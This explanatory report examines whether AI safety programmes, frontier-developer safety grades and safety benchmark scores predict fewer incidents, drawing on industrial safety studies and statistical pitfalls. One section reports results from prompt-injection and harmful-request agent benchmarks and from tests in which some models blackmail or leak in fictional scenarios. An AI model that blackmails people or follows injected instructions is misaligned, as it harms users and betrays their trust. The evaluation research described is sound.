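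One of the model's 22 inputs is how effective responsible AI is, so the 50% depends on an assumption about the effect that a reader might cite it to prove. If the modellers had assumed that programmes have no effect on incidents, the simulation would have shown no reduction. The model may still be useful to a company that already has a good estimate of effectiveness and wants to know what that would mean for its revenue. Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues describe their results as "directional rather than exact".

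They also had to estimate how often incidents happen to a company without a full programme, and they arrived at 2% a year in four steps:

1. About 78% of midsize and large enterprises use AI, which makes roughly 1 million organisations.
2. The AI Incident Database received 233 incidents in 2024, and 233 divided by 1 million is about 0.02%.
3. They assumed that only one in ten publicised incidents reaches the database, which raises the rate to 0.2%.
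4. They assumed that unpublicised incidents are ten times as common as publicised ones, which raises it to 2%.

Both multipliers of ten are guesses. The rate would be about 0.2% if each were three and 21% if each were 30. The 233 incidents are also a poor starting point, because many are scams or deepfakes for which no midsize company was responsible, and a few large companies account for several incidents each.

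The claim that programmes halve the risk could be true at any baseline, but halving a higher baseline prevents more incidents. At a baseline of 2% a year, a full programme would prevent one incident a year for every 100 companies that adopted it. At 0.2%, it would prevent one for every 1,000.

### How much do access controls matter?

IBM publishes an annual study of data breaches, and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). In about one in five, attackers had targeted AI models or applications. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of the organisations targeted in this way lacked proper AI access controls, the rules and technical checks that determine who can use a system.

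The 92% means little without knowing what share of all organisations lacked such controls. If that share were also 92%, the organisations with AI breaches would be typical. Press coverage often leaves this comparison out, as FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) did. But IBM also reports that only 40% of the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data, which implies that about 60% did not.

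These figures allow a rough estimate of the relative risk, which is the rate of AI breaches among organisations without the controls divided by the rate among those with them. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 21% had an AI breach, or about 126 of the 602.

| | Organisations | Of these, with an AI breach |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI access controls | 361 | 116 (32%) |
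| With AI access controls | 241 | 10 (4%) |

The percentages alone give the same result, since (0.92 / 0.60) / (0.08 / 0.40) is about 7.7. This association is much stronger than any in the EY or BCG surveys. There is also a good engineering reason to expect an association, because a system is harder to misuse when attackers cannot get into it.

However, the calculation assumes that both percentages refer to the same controls, and IBM's wording suggests that they may not. The 92% lacked "proper" controls, which according to Emerging Europe include role-based access (giving each person only the access their job requires) and multifactor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity). The 40% is the share that used any access controls on AI at all. Some of that 40% may have had controls that were not "proper", in which case more than 60% of the sample lacked proper ones. The relative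 risk falls quickly as that share rises:

| Share of all breached organisations without proper controls | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 4.9 |
| 80% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 1.3 |

Small changes in wording do shift answers this much. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, 63% of organisations had no governance policies to manage AI or detect its unapproved use, but 87% had no policies or processes to mitigate AI risk.

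The estimate of 7.7 could also be too low. Organisations that run no AI models of their own lack AI access controls, but they also have no AI to attack. If such organisations made up a fifth of the sample, the relative risk among the rest would be 11.5.

Hindsight is another problem, because the interviews took place after the breaches. A security manager whose AI system has just been breached may well conclude that it lacked proper controls. Such judgements can change the estimate substantially, because only about ten organisations with an AI breach were counted as having proper controls. If ten of the other 116 would have called their controls proper before the breach, moving them to the other row of the table lowers the relative risk from 7.7 to about 3.8.

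### What a sample of breached organisations leaves out

Every organisation in IBM's study had a data breach, so the relative risk concerns which kind of breach an organisation had, not whether it had one.

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 firms without AI access controls have an AI breach and 80 have another kind of breach. Among 1,000 firms with the controls, both numbers are halved, to 10 and 40, because the controls also make the firms' other systems harder to enter. The controls have halved the risk of an AI breach, but a researcher who interviews only breached firms will find that AI breaches make up 20% of cases in both groups, and could conclude that the controls do nothing.

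The error can also make controls look more effective than they are. Suppose the controls have no effect, but the firms that use them are larger and have twice as many other breaches. Then 1,000 firms with controls have 20 AI breaches and 160 others. AI breaches make up 11% of their breaches, compared with 20% for firms without controls, so the controls seem to cut the risk by almost half. Having any breach is a collider here, since both AI breaches and other breaches bring a firm into the study.

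IBM's 2025 edition stated that ungoverned AI systems "are more likely to be breached", but the study cannot show that because it included no unbreached organisations. The report's methods section is more cautious, explaining that the researchers did not choose organisations at random, that margins of error do not apply, that the sample probably leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, and that omitted variables might explain the results.

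The same edition lists 30 factors that were associated with higher or lower breach costs. Breaches at organisations with AI governance policies cost about $147,000 less than average. Another 20 factors, from encryption to board oversight, were associated with lower costs, and all 21 differences were between $111,000 and $227,000. IBM looked at each factor in isolation. If each difference were a separate effect, an organisation with all 21 factors would save about $3.8 million of the $4.44 million average cost of a breach. More likely, well-run organisations have many of these factors at once, so the figure for each factor includes much the same savings.

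### Who sets up a safety programme?

All of these comparisons are harder to interpret because organisations do not adopt programmes at random. The most detailed evidence of this is in Ahmed and Jia (2024), *Human Capital’s Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*. Their research assistants searched the web for the responsible AI principles of 8,734 firms that held AI patents or were recruiting for AI jobs. Only 125 firms had published any, and 86 of those were public companies, although the great majority of firms in the sample were private or startups.

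Ahmed and Jia then looked at what predicted adoption, controlling for each firm's size, revenue, research spending and industry. Firms that published more AI research were more likely to have principles, and so were firms that advertised more jobs for AI scientists with PhDs. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of these adverts was associated with 22% higher odds of adoption. The number of AI patents had no clear association with adoption. Ahmed and Jia argue that AI scientists care about responsible AI and are scarce enough to bargain for it, so firms publish principles partly to attract them.

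That explanation also rests on correlations. But whatever the reason for the pattern, firms with principles employ different people and do different work from firms without them. Excellent scientists might build more reliable systems, which would make principles look effective, or more ambitious systems that fail in new ways and attract more press, which would make principles look useless. Ahmed and Jia found that the principles are very similar from firm to firm, with privacy, transparency and fairness as the main themes. If firms with principles differ from one another in how often their AI fails, the wording of those principles is unlikely to be the reason.

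Industry matters as well. In EY's survey, 74% of technology, media and telecoms companies had a committee to oversee their AI principles, compared with 61% of companies in other industries. Companies in the first group also depend more on AI, so they have more opportunities for something to go wrong.

Financial trouble may lead a firm both to cut its safety staff and to rush its products. Ahmed and Jia mention that many firms cut their AI ethics teams during rounds of layoffs. A survey would then link the lack of safety staff to product failures, even if rushing had caused all of them.

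Incidents also lead organisations to set up programmes. IBM reports that more than half of the breached organisations plan to invest in AI security and governance tools as a result, and 64% plan to spend more on security in general. EY and BCG report no dates for the programmes or the failures, so some of the programmes in their surveys may have been set up after the failures.

Finally, organisations with a programme tend to find and record more of their own failures, as the hospital units with good leadership did with drug errors.

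These biases work in opposite directions. Good management, money and flattering self-reports make programmes look more effective than they are, while greater use of AI, better detection and programmes being set up after incidents make them look less effective. A researcher therefore cannot assume that the published figures exaggerate the benefit and adjust them downwards.

### When a useful team looks harmful

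In the first invented example, safety teams did nothing but seemed to protect labs, because the labs with teams mostly had limited deployment. Now suppose that labs set up teams when they face more risk, so that most of the teams are at labs that deploy widely. Here are 200 different labs:

| Deployment | Labs with a team | Of these, with an incident | Labs without a team | Of these, with an incident |
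|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Wide | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All labs | 100 | 25 (25%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

Labs with a team have a lower incident rate at both levels of deployment. But in the bottom row, which combines the two levels, their rate is 25%, compared with 16% for labs without a team. Doctors know this problem well, because a drug they give mainly to the sickest patients can seem to kill people.

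If deployment is the only confounder, adjusting for it reverses the result. Half of the 200 labs have limited deployment and half have wide deployment, so the adjusted rate with a team is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. Without a team it is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%.

The raw gap also splits into a treatment effect and a selection effect. Without their teams, 34 of the 100 labs that had them would have had an incident (10% of the 20 with limited deployment and 40% of the 80 with wide deployment). In fact 25 did, so the treatment effect is a reduction of nine percentage points. The selection effect is the 18-point difference between that 34% and the 16% rate at the labs without teams. Together, the two effects make the incident rate nine points higher at labs with teams, which is the raw gap.

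Abolishing safety teams would cause nine more incidents a year, though a legislator who took the raw rates as causal might expect it to prevent nine. Requiring a team at the 100 labs without one would prevent six a year, provided that the new teams worked as well as the existing ones.

Anyone with the full table could make this correction, but the published surveys do not include one. EY and BCG each give a single percentage, without breaking it down by how much AI the companies use. A hidden cause would have to be stronger to explain away a relative risk of 7.7 than a difference of 30%, but readers cannot adjust either figure for even the obvious confounders using the published data.

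### Nine companies with grades

Most of the organisations in these surveys use AI that someone else built, but laws such as California's SB 53 mainly concern frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models. The best-known comparison of these developers' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action against large-scale risks from AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the index's reviewers share the institute's concerns.

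For the summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew about, and each decided how to weight the indicators. The institute converted the letters into numbers up to 4.3 and averaged them. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

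Most of the indicators concern what a company does, promises or discloses, such as whether it lets outsiders test a model before release or has published a whistleblowing policy. Because the experts relied mainly on public information, the institute says it is hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. This year, for the first time, xAI did not answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh, perhaps partly for that reason.

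A researcher testing whether companies with higher grades have fewer incidents would first have to remove the incident record from the grades. The institute added "Major Safety Incidents & Response" as an indicator in the current harms domain in this edition, so a company with a bad record can get a lower grade because of it. If the indicator were left in, the researcher would partly be correlating incidents with themselves.

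In Agarwal and Nene's ranking of organisations in the AI Incident Database, Facebook, Google and OpenAI were among the five with the most incidents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which owns Facebook, are all in the top four of the Index. The number of people who use these companies' products explains this overlap much better than the idea that good safety practices cause incidents.

With only nine companies, a correlation also has to be stronger than about 0.67 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a moderate benefit from good practices would probably go unnoticed.

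Even a perfect correlation would not show what caused it, because the companies also differ in country, revenue, number of users, the capability of their models, and whether they release their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. If each of these five traits had only two levels, there would be 32 combinations, and nine companies could fill at most nine of them. Adjusting for these traits requires companies with good and bad practices in the same combination, but most combinations would have no companies.

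Whether a company releases its models' weights is especially hard to adjust for. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models like its own, whose customers decide which safety controls to build in. Once a company releases weights, its practices may have less effect on what happens later, and it may never hear about the harm. Its incident record would then differ from Anthropic's even if the two companies had identical safety teams.

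Many of the practices in the Index aim to prevent catastrophes that have not occurred at any of the nine companies, so there are no such incidents to correlate with the practices. If each company had the same yearly risk, independently of the others, a year without a catastrophe at any of them would be consistent with a risk as high as 28% per company, at the 95% confidence level. One such year is therefore weak evidence about whether the practices work or are needed.

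Following the same companies over time would control for some of the fixed differences between them, such as their country. This is easier now that 35 of the Index's 37 indicators also appear in the previous edition. But frontier developers often change at the same time. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Their models also became much more capable over the same period. If incidents rise next year, nobody will be able to tell from company records how much the weaker pledges contributed.

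Workplace safety regulators can compare thousands of similar firms. There are too few frontier developers for that, so researchers who study them have to compare units smaller than a company. A developer has one board and one whistleblowing policy, but it has many products and millions of users, and it can add a safeguard for some of them before others. Researchers can then compare the groups to test whether the safeguard works, but they cannot measure the board's contribution this way because the board oversees every product at once.

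## What have studies in other industries found about safety programmes?

Thousands of factories, building sites and chemical plants have kept accident records for decades. Researchers can use these records to try to separate the effects of a safety programme from the characteristics of the sites that adopt it, which they could not do with the surveys of AI safety programmes.

### A certificate for managing safety

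Much of the research concerns OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing workplace safety that came into effect in 1999 and led to a newer standard, ISO 45001. To be certified, a workplace has to satisfy an outside auditor that it follows certain procedures, such as assessing risks systematically, but it does not have to show that fewer people get hurt.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with workplace-level injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They found that the workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is a selection effect.

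To remove it, the researchers first used propensity score matching. This means estimating how likely each workplace was to become certified, given its recorded characteristics, and pairing certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had a similar probability. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Here is an invented example, in injuries per 100 workers:

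| | Before certification | After certification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified workplaces | 10 | 6 | −40% |
| Matched workplaces | 12 | 9 | −25% |

If the certified workplaces had followed the same trend as the others, their rate would have fallen by 25%, to 7.5. It fell to 6 instead, so the estimated effect is a 20% reduction from 7.5. Comparing only the "after" figures would give an estimate of 33%, because the certified workplaces were safer to begin with.

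The actual estimate was also 20% for all injuries and illnesses, and 24% for those that led to a job transfer or restricted duties. It is valid only if certified workplaces would have followed the same trend as their matches without certification. That would not be true if, for example, a new manager both applied for a certificate and replaced dangerous machines. BSI, which sells certification, says the study included roughly 300 certified workplaces and calls the result conclusive proof.

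By contrast, a larger Danish study found little change in adopters' relative risk of severe accidents after certification. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified systems with 12,297 that did not. Adopters' risk was already 14% lower than non-adopters' two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after.

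One explanation is that safer workplaces seek certificates, which then have no effect on safety. Another is that workplaces become safer while preparing for the audit, in which case a comparison that starts two years before certification could miss part of the benefit. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest further fall.

Certified workplaces in Denmark were also exempt from visits by the labour inspectorate, according to Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022) in *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*. If inspections prevent accidents, losing them could have offset some of the certificate's benefit. Madsen and colleagues also found that certified workplaces reported more safety work on average, but that a small group had thorough procedures and little practical prevention, which could be a sign that the procedures were for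 show.

### When dangerous industries seek certificates

Selection can also make certificates look worse than they are. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a national survey of 5,147 Spanish firms. In construction, 45% of firms were certified and there were 150 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 29% and 18 in public administration and education. Across 51 sectors, the correlation between the share of certified firms and the rate of minor accidents was about 0.62. The researchers suggest that firms in dangerous industries are under more pressure to look responsible.

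Within the building industry, however, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 186. This is compatible with the American result, since certificates can be most common in dangerous industries and still be more common among the safer firms in each. The certified building firms were also larger, and larger firms tend to have fewer minor accidents per employee.

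These two kinds of selection partly cancel out. Among all the firms, certified ones had 13% fewer minor accidents per employee. Adjusting for sector strengthened the association, and then adjusting for size weakened it. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues conclude that certification is only loosely related to safety, partly because certification, sector and size together explained less than 5% of the variation in minor accidents. But that low percentage mainly means that a certificate is a poor guide to any one firm's record, which depends heavily on chance. The average effect could still be large enough to matter.

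Smaller studies add little evidence. *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury rate* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2015) compared three certified companies in Iran with three uncertified ones. Only one of the certified companies improved, and the full analysis showed no clear effect. Although the study covered 998 injuries, only three companies had the certificate, so a change of management at one of them could have altered the result.

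### How an estimate became a slogan

*Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to ...* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) evaluated a different certificate in Ontario, Canada. It matched 346 certified firms with 310 uncertified ones and found that injuries causing time off work fell by 28% at the certified firms relative to the uncertified ones. IHSA, which runs the scheme, now advertises in its *COR Safer Workplaces Billboard* that certified workplaces "are proven to be 28% safer".

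The study supports a narrower claim. Injuries that caused no time off did not fall at certified firms relative to the other firms, and certification had no effect outside construction. Macpherson and McLeod say that unmeasured selection may have biased the result even in construction.

Counting only injuries that cause time off creates another problem, because a firm can reduce the count by giving injured workers light duties instead of sending them home. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026), a study of another Ontario scheme, raises this possibility. It found only limited evidence of an overall fall in injuries among 1,680 participating firms.

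### A programme without penalties

The US chemical industry created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. The industry's reputation had suffered badly from disasters such as the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Members of its trade association had to adopt a code of more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. A decade later, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

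King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme with data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. From 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members.

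The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have cited real reductions and credited the programme. The comparison with non-members makes that claim doubtful.

The evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, that test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have pushed non-members to improve by drawing critics' attention to them. If so, comparing the two groups makes the programme look worse than it was.

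A study of accidents rather than emissions reached a more favourable result. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. Using propensity score matching, they estimated that Responsible Care prevented 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. A different method gave an estimate of 2.99, a reduction of 69%.

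The second method uses an instrument, something that influences whether a firm joins but has no other connection with accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the pressure that firms faced from pollution regulators. An instrument can account for hidden differences between members and non-members, which matching cannot. But if the same pressure also led firms to replace old valves and pipes, the method would wrongly credit Responsible Care with preventing the accidents that those repairs prevented. The estimates from the two methods differ by a factor of more than four, although they come from the same researchers and the same data.

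In 2005 the programme began to require certification by independent auditors. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010, reports no statistically significant effect of this change on accidents.

### Inspections chosen at random

Workplace inspections are hard to evaluate because inspectors often go where an accident has just happened. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than others, which makes inspections look harmful. But injury rates usually fall after a sudden spike, whether or not an inspector visits, so comparing a workplace's injury rates before and after a visit makes inspections look useful.

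California's regulator, Cal/OSHA, avoided both problems by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the improvement lasted at least five years.

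The researchers measured injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of firms' injury logs, because an inspection does not change the incentive to file claims. Levine testified to Congress that inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace becomes safer. When the federal regulator fined a few large plants for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled.

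They found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put firms out of business. Their estimates for sales were less precise, compatible with anything from an 8% fall to a 9% rise.

The experiment tested inspections rather than safety programmes, and only at firms with a single site and at least ten employees. Levine told Congress that the evidence for the federal government's own voluntary safety programme was much weaker. Its members have injury rates well below their industry's average, but a below-average rate is a condition of membership. Suppose a group of average firms adopts the programme's methods, which have no effect. Some of the firms will have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those can join, so the members will appear to have improved after adopting the methods.

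### When the law requires a programme

Since 1991, California has required every employer to have a safety programme, with procedures for finding hazards, correcting them and training workers. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, by Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2011), found that the state's workplace death rate did not improve relative to other states' rates after the law took effect. They note that firms may respond to a mandate by doing as little as they can get away with.

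Inspectors often asked only whether the employer had a written document, yet workplaces inspected for the first time were no more likely to have one after 20 years of the law than at the start. Injuries fell at businesses that inspectors had cited for breaking the law's more specific requirements. Mendeloff called the effects "real, but not very large" in Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012).

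This case is the closest of these to a law that requires AI developers to have a safety framework. It suggests that such a law will achieve little if the regulator checks only that the framework exists.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Estimates for workplace safety certificates range from no effect to a reduction of 28%. This is only a weak reason to doubt a claim that an AI safety programme halves incidents, as in PwC's simulation, because AI differs from factory work in ways that affect both the programmes and the research.

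Minor workplace accidents are far more common than deaths, so a study needs fewer workers to detect a fall in them. At the rates in the Spanish survey, a study with about 6,000 workers in each of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in minor accidents. It would need about 1.4 million workers in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 20% fall in deaths. If ten AI developers each averaged one severe incident a year, and five of them adopted a practice that cut their rate by 20%, researchers would need about 70 years of data to have the same chance of detecting the effect.

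King and Lenox studied emissions partly because accidents were too rare to reveal much about a firm. AI researchers can do something similar by counting minor failures, but these may be a poor guide to severe ones. In the Spanish survey, building had more minor accidents than any other sector but a below-average rate of fatal ones. Certified firms had fewer minor accidents than uncertified firms but a much higher rate of fatal ones, though there were so few deaths that a few bad accidents could explain this.

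Workers' compensation also gives researchers a record of injuries that does not depend on the safety programme. An injured worker has a reason to file a claim, and the employer is easy to identify. Someone harmed by an AI system may not know that AI was involved.

There are few frontier developers, which makes them hard to study but might make them easier to supervise. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear operators oversee one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members and the backing of a government regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The institute is a single case without a comparison group, so it is much weaker evidence than the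 Californian experiment, but nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely than a machine shop does.

Factory hazards also change more slowly than AI. A guard on a metal press works much the same way for decades, so a finding that inspections prevent injuries for five years is still useful when researchers publish it. ChatGPT did not exist five years ago, and a safeguard that works on one model may fail on the next.

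The analogy is better for hospitals, banks and other organisations that use AI built by someone else, because there are thousands of them and many use similar systems for similar tasks. The Danish researchers were able to carry out their study because one national register listed certified workplaces and another listed accidents. Researchers could use the same method for AI if equivalent registers existed.

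## Does a higher safety benchmark score mean a safer model?

Only a few companies build frontier models, but they release many of them, and a researcher can run the same safety benchmark on dozens of models. People who cite the resulting scores may be making any of three claims:

- prediction: models with higher scores do less harm in use
- choice: an organisation that picks the higher-scoring of two models will cause less harm
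- requirement: if a law makes developers raise their scores, harm will fall

A safety score can predict accidents and help someone choose the safer model, even though requiring a higher score may not prevent accidents. Suppose, as an invented example, that more capable models (those that do better on general tests of knowledge and reasoning) make fewer mistakes at work. Each extra standard deviation of capability, roughly the typical distance from the average, prevents 10 accidents per million tasks. The safety score has a correlation of 0.8 with capability and no other connection with accidents.

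Suppose models that score one standard deviation higher on a safety benchmark have eight fewer accidents per million tasks, on average, but only because they are more capable. A hospital that switches to a higher-scoring model can expect that reduction, because it gets the capability along with the score. But a law that makes developers raise their scores by the same amount will prevent no accidents if they do it without making their models more capable.

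### How closely do safety scores follow capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this for a wide range of benchmarks. Their main results concern 26 chat models, and their method had four steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 tests of capability, such as school maths problems and medical exam questions.
2. They rescaled the scores on each test to have the same average and spread.
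3. They calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. Its value for a model is that model's capability score.
4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. This compares two rankings, and it is 1 if they put the models in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and around 0 if they are unrelated.

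A single number can summarize 12 tests well only if their scores are strongly correlated. The first component captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores. The average correlation between the capability tests was 0.675. If every pair of tests had exactly that correlation, the first component would capture a similar share, (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or 70%.

Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with the models' capability. The correlation was 0.787 for MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to 80 questions, and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the two main US college entrance exams have a correlation of 0.815. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

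MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure which answers people like, so more capable models unsurprisingly do well on them. The models also ranged from very small to some of the largest then available to download, and a wide range makes correlations stronger. If the models differed only half as much in capability, a correlation of 0.79 would fall to about 0.54, assuming a straight-line relation. A government comparing only the five best models might find little correlation.

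A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure safety. If more capable models cause fewer accidents, scores on a good test of accident risk should correlate with capability. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. The criticism in *Safetywashing* is mostly about whether a higher score comes from safety work or from general capability, which matters more to a regulator setting a requirement than to a hospital choosing a model.

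### An audit of four benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) examines four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent ignores instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it comes across. AgentHarm consists of requests to carry out harmful multi-step tasks.

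The researchers tested up to 22 models from nine developers, all from 2024 and 2025. Only five models completed AgentDojo, which is too few to conclude much about that benchmark.

The usual score for R-Judge is called F1. It combines precision, the share of records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

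A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is p, the share of test records that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so p is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. If a law set the minimum F1 at 0.65, the program would pass and all five models would fail.

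Models with similar F1 scores can behave very differently, as two of the others show. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records and caught a little over half of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.702. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4% of the safe records because it called nearly everything unsafe, but its published figures also imply an F1 of about 0.70. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B. The program that always answers "unsafe" would get 0.50.

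The choice of score also determines whether R-Judge seems to measure capability. Wang and colleagues compared 20 models' results with their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions:

| How R-Judge is scored | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Recall (unsafe records caught) | 0.40 | 0.32 |
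| Specificity (safe records recognised) | 0.16 | 0.07 |

All four rows use the same answers from the same models, yet a critic could quote 0.76 to dismiss R-Judge as merely a capability test, and a defender could quote 0.07.

### Three benchmarks, three winners

Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. A buyer who relied on one benchmark would choose a different model depending on which it was:

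| Model | AgentHarm safety | InjecAgent robustness | R-Judge specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | **0.89** | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | **0.94** | 0.79 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | **0.97** |

The figures in bold are the highest among all 18 models. The benchmarks measure different behaviour, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. Their disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions, because each benchmark gave much the same ranking when the researchers used only half of its items. It would therefore be a mistake to treat any one of them as a measure of safety in general.

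The correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64 across the researchers' first seven models, but +0.02 across 18. The first figure seemed to show a trade-off, in which models that recognised harmless behaviour were also more likely to do harm. But if two scores are unrelated, a sample of seven models will still produce a correlation of 0.64 or stronger, in either direction, about 14% of the time. The second figure is also uncertain, since leaving out one developer at a time gave values between −0.22 and +0.39.

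Capability can also affect a safety score through the scoring rules. AgentHarm counts an agent as safe if it tries to carry out a harmful task and fails, which may have improved the score of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in the sample. But weakness cannot fully explain that score, because Mistral-Nemo did even worse on GPQA and got only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

InjecAgent's score leaves out responses that do not follow the required format, and weaker models produce more of them. Only 116 of Llama-3.1-8B's 300 responses were valid, and it resisted the attack in 32% of those. Counting the invalid responses as safe would raise its score to 74%, while counting them as successful attacks would lower it to 12%.

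### What remains after adjusting for capability

The researchers then tested whether the safety scores were related to other behaviour among models of similar capability. They averaged MMLU and GPQA into one measure of general knowledge and removed the part of each ranking that this measure predicted. They correlated what was left with three outcomes: succeeding at customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

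| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent robustness, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm safety, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Among the adjusted correlations, only the +0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreaks was statistically significant. Both test whether a model complies with harmful requests, and their agreement is reassuring, but it is little evidence about other kinds of safety. The estimate is also imprecise: it could be anywhere from +0.17 to +0.97 after allowing for similarities among models from the same developer.

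The other eight adjusted figures are only weak evidence that the scores are uninformative, because the study had low statistical power. With 18 models, a true correlation of 0.4 would reach significance only about 35% of the time. The true correlation would have to be about 0.62 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance.

The −0.44 in the top row shrank to −0.16, with a margin of error that included zero, when the researchers extended the sample to 40 models, so it is weak evidence that more knowledgeable models are more inclined to blackmail people. Models with similar knowledge could also behave very differently. On a scale where 1 means no blackmail or leaks, o3-mini scored 0.99, xAI's Grok-4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. Something other than general knowledge must account for those gaps. The developers' training methods are an obvious candidate, but the study did not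 test them.

The audit compares tests with other tests. None of its three outcomes is harm that models cause in use, so the audit cannot confirm or refute even the prediction that models with higher safety scores do less harm.

### When is it right to adjust?

A hospital choosing between two finished models needs to know how each model as a whole would perform on the hospital's tasks. It should not adjust their safety scores for capability, because it cannot combine the safety training of one with the capability of the other.

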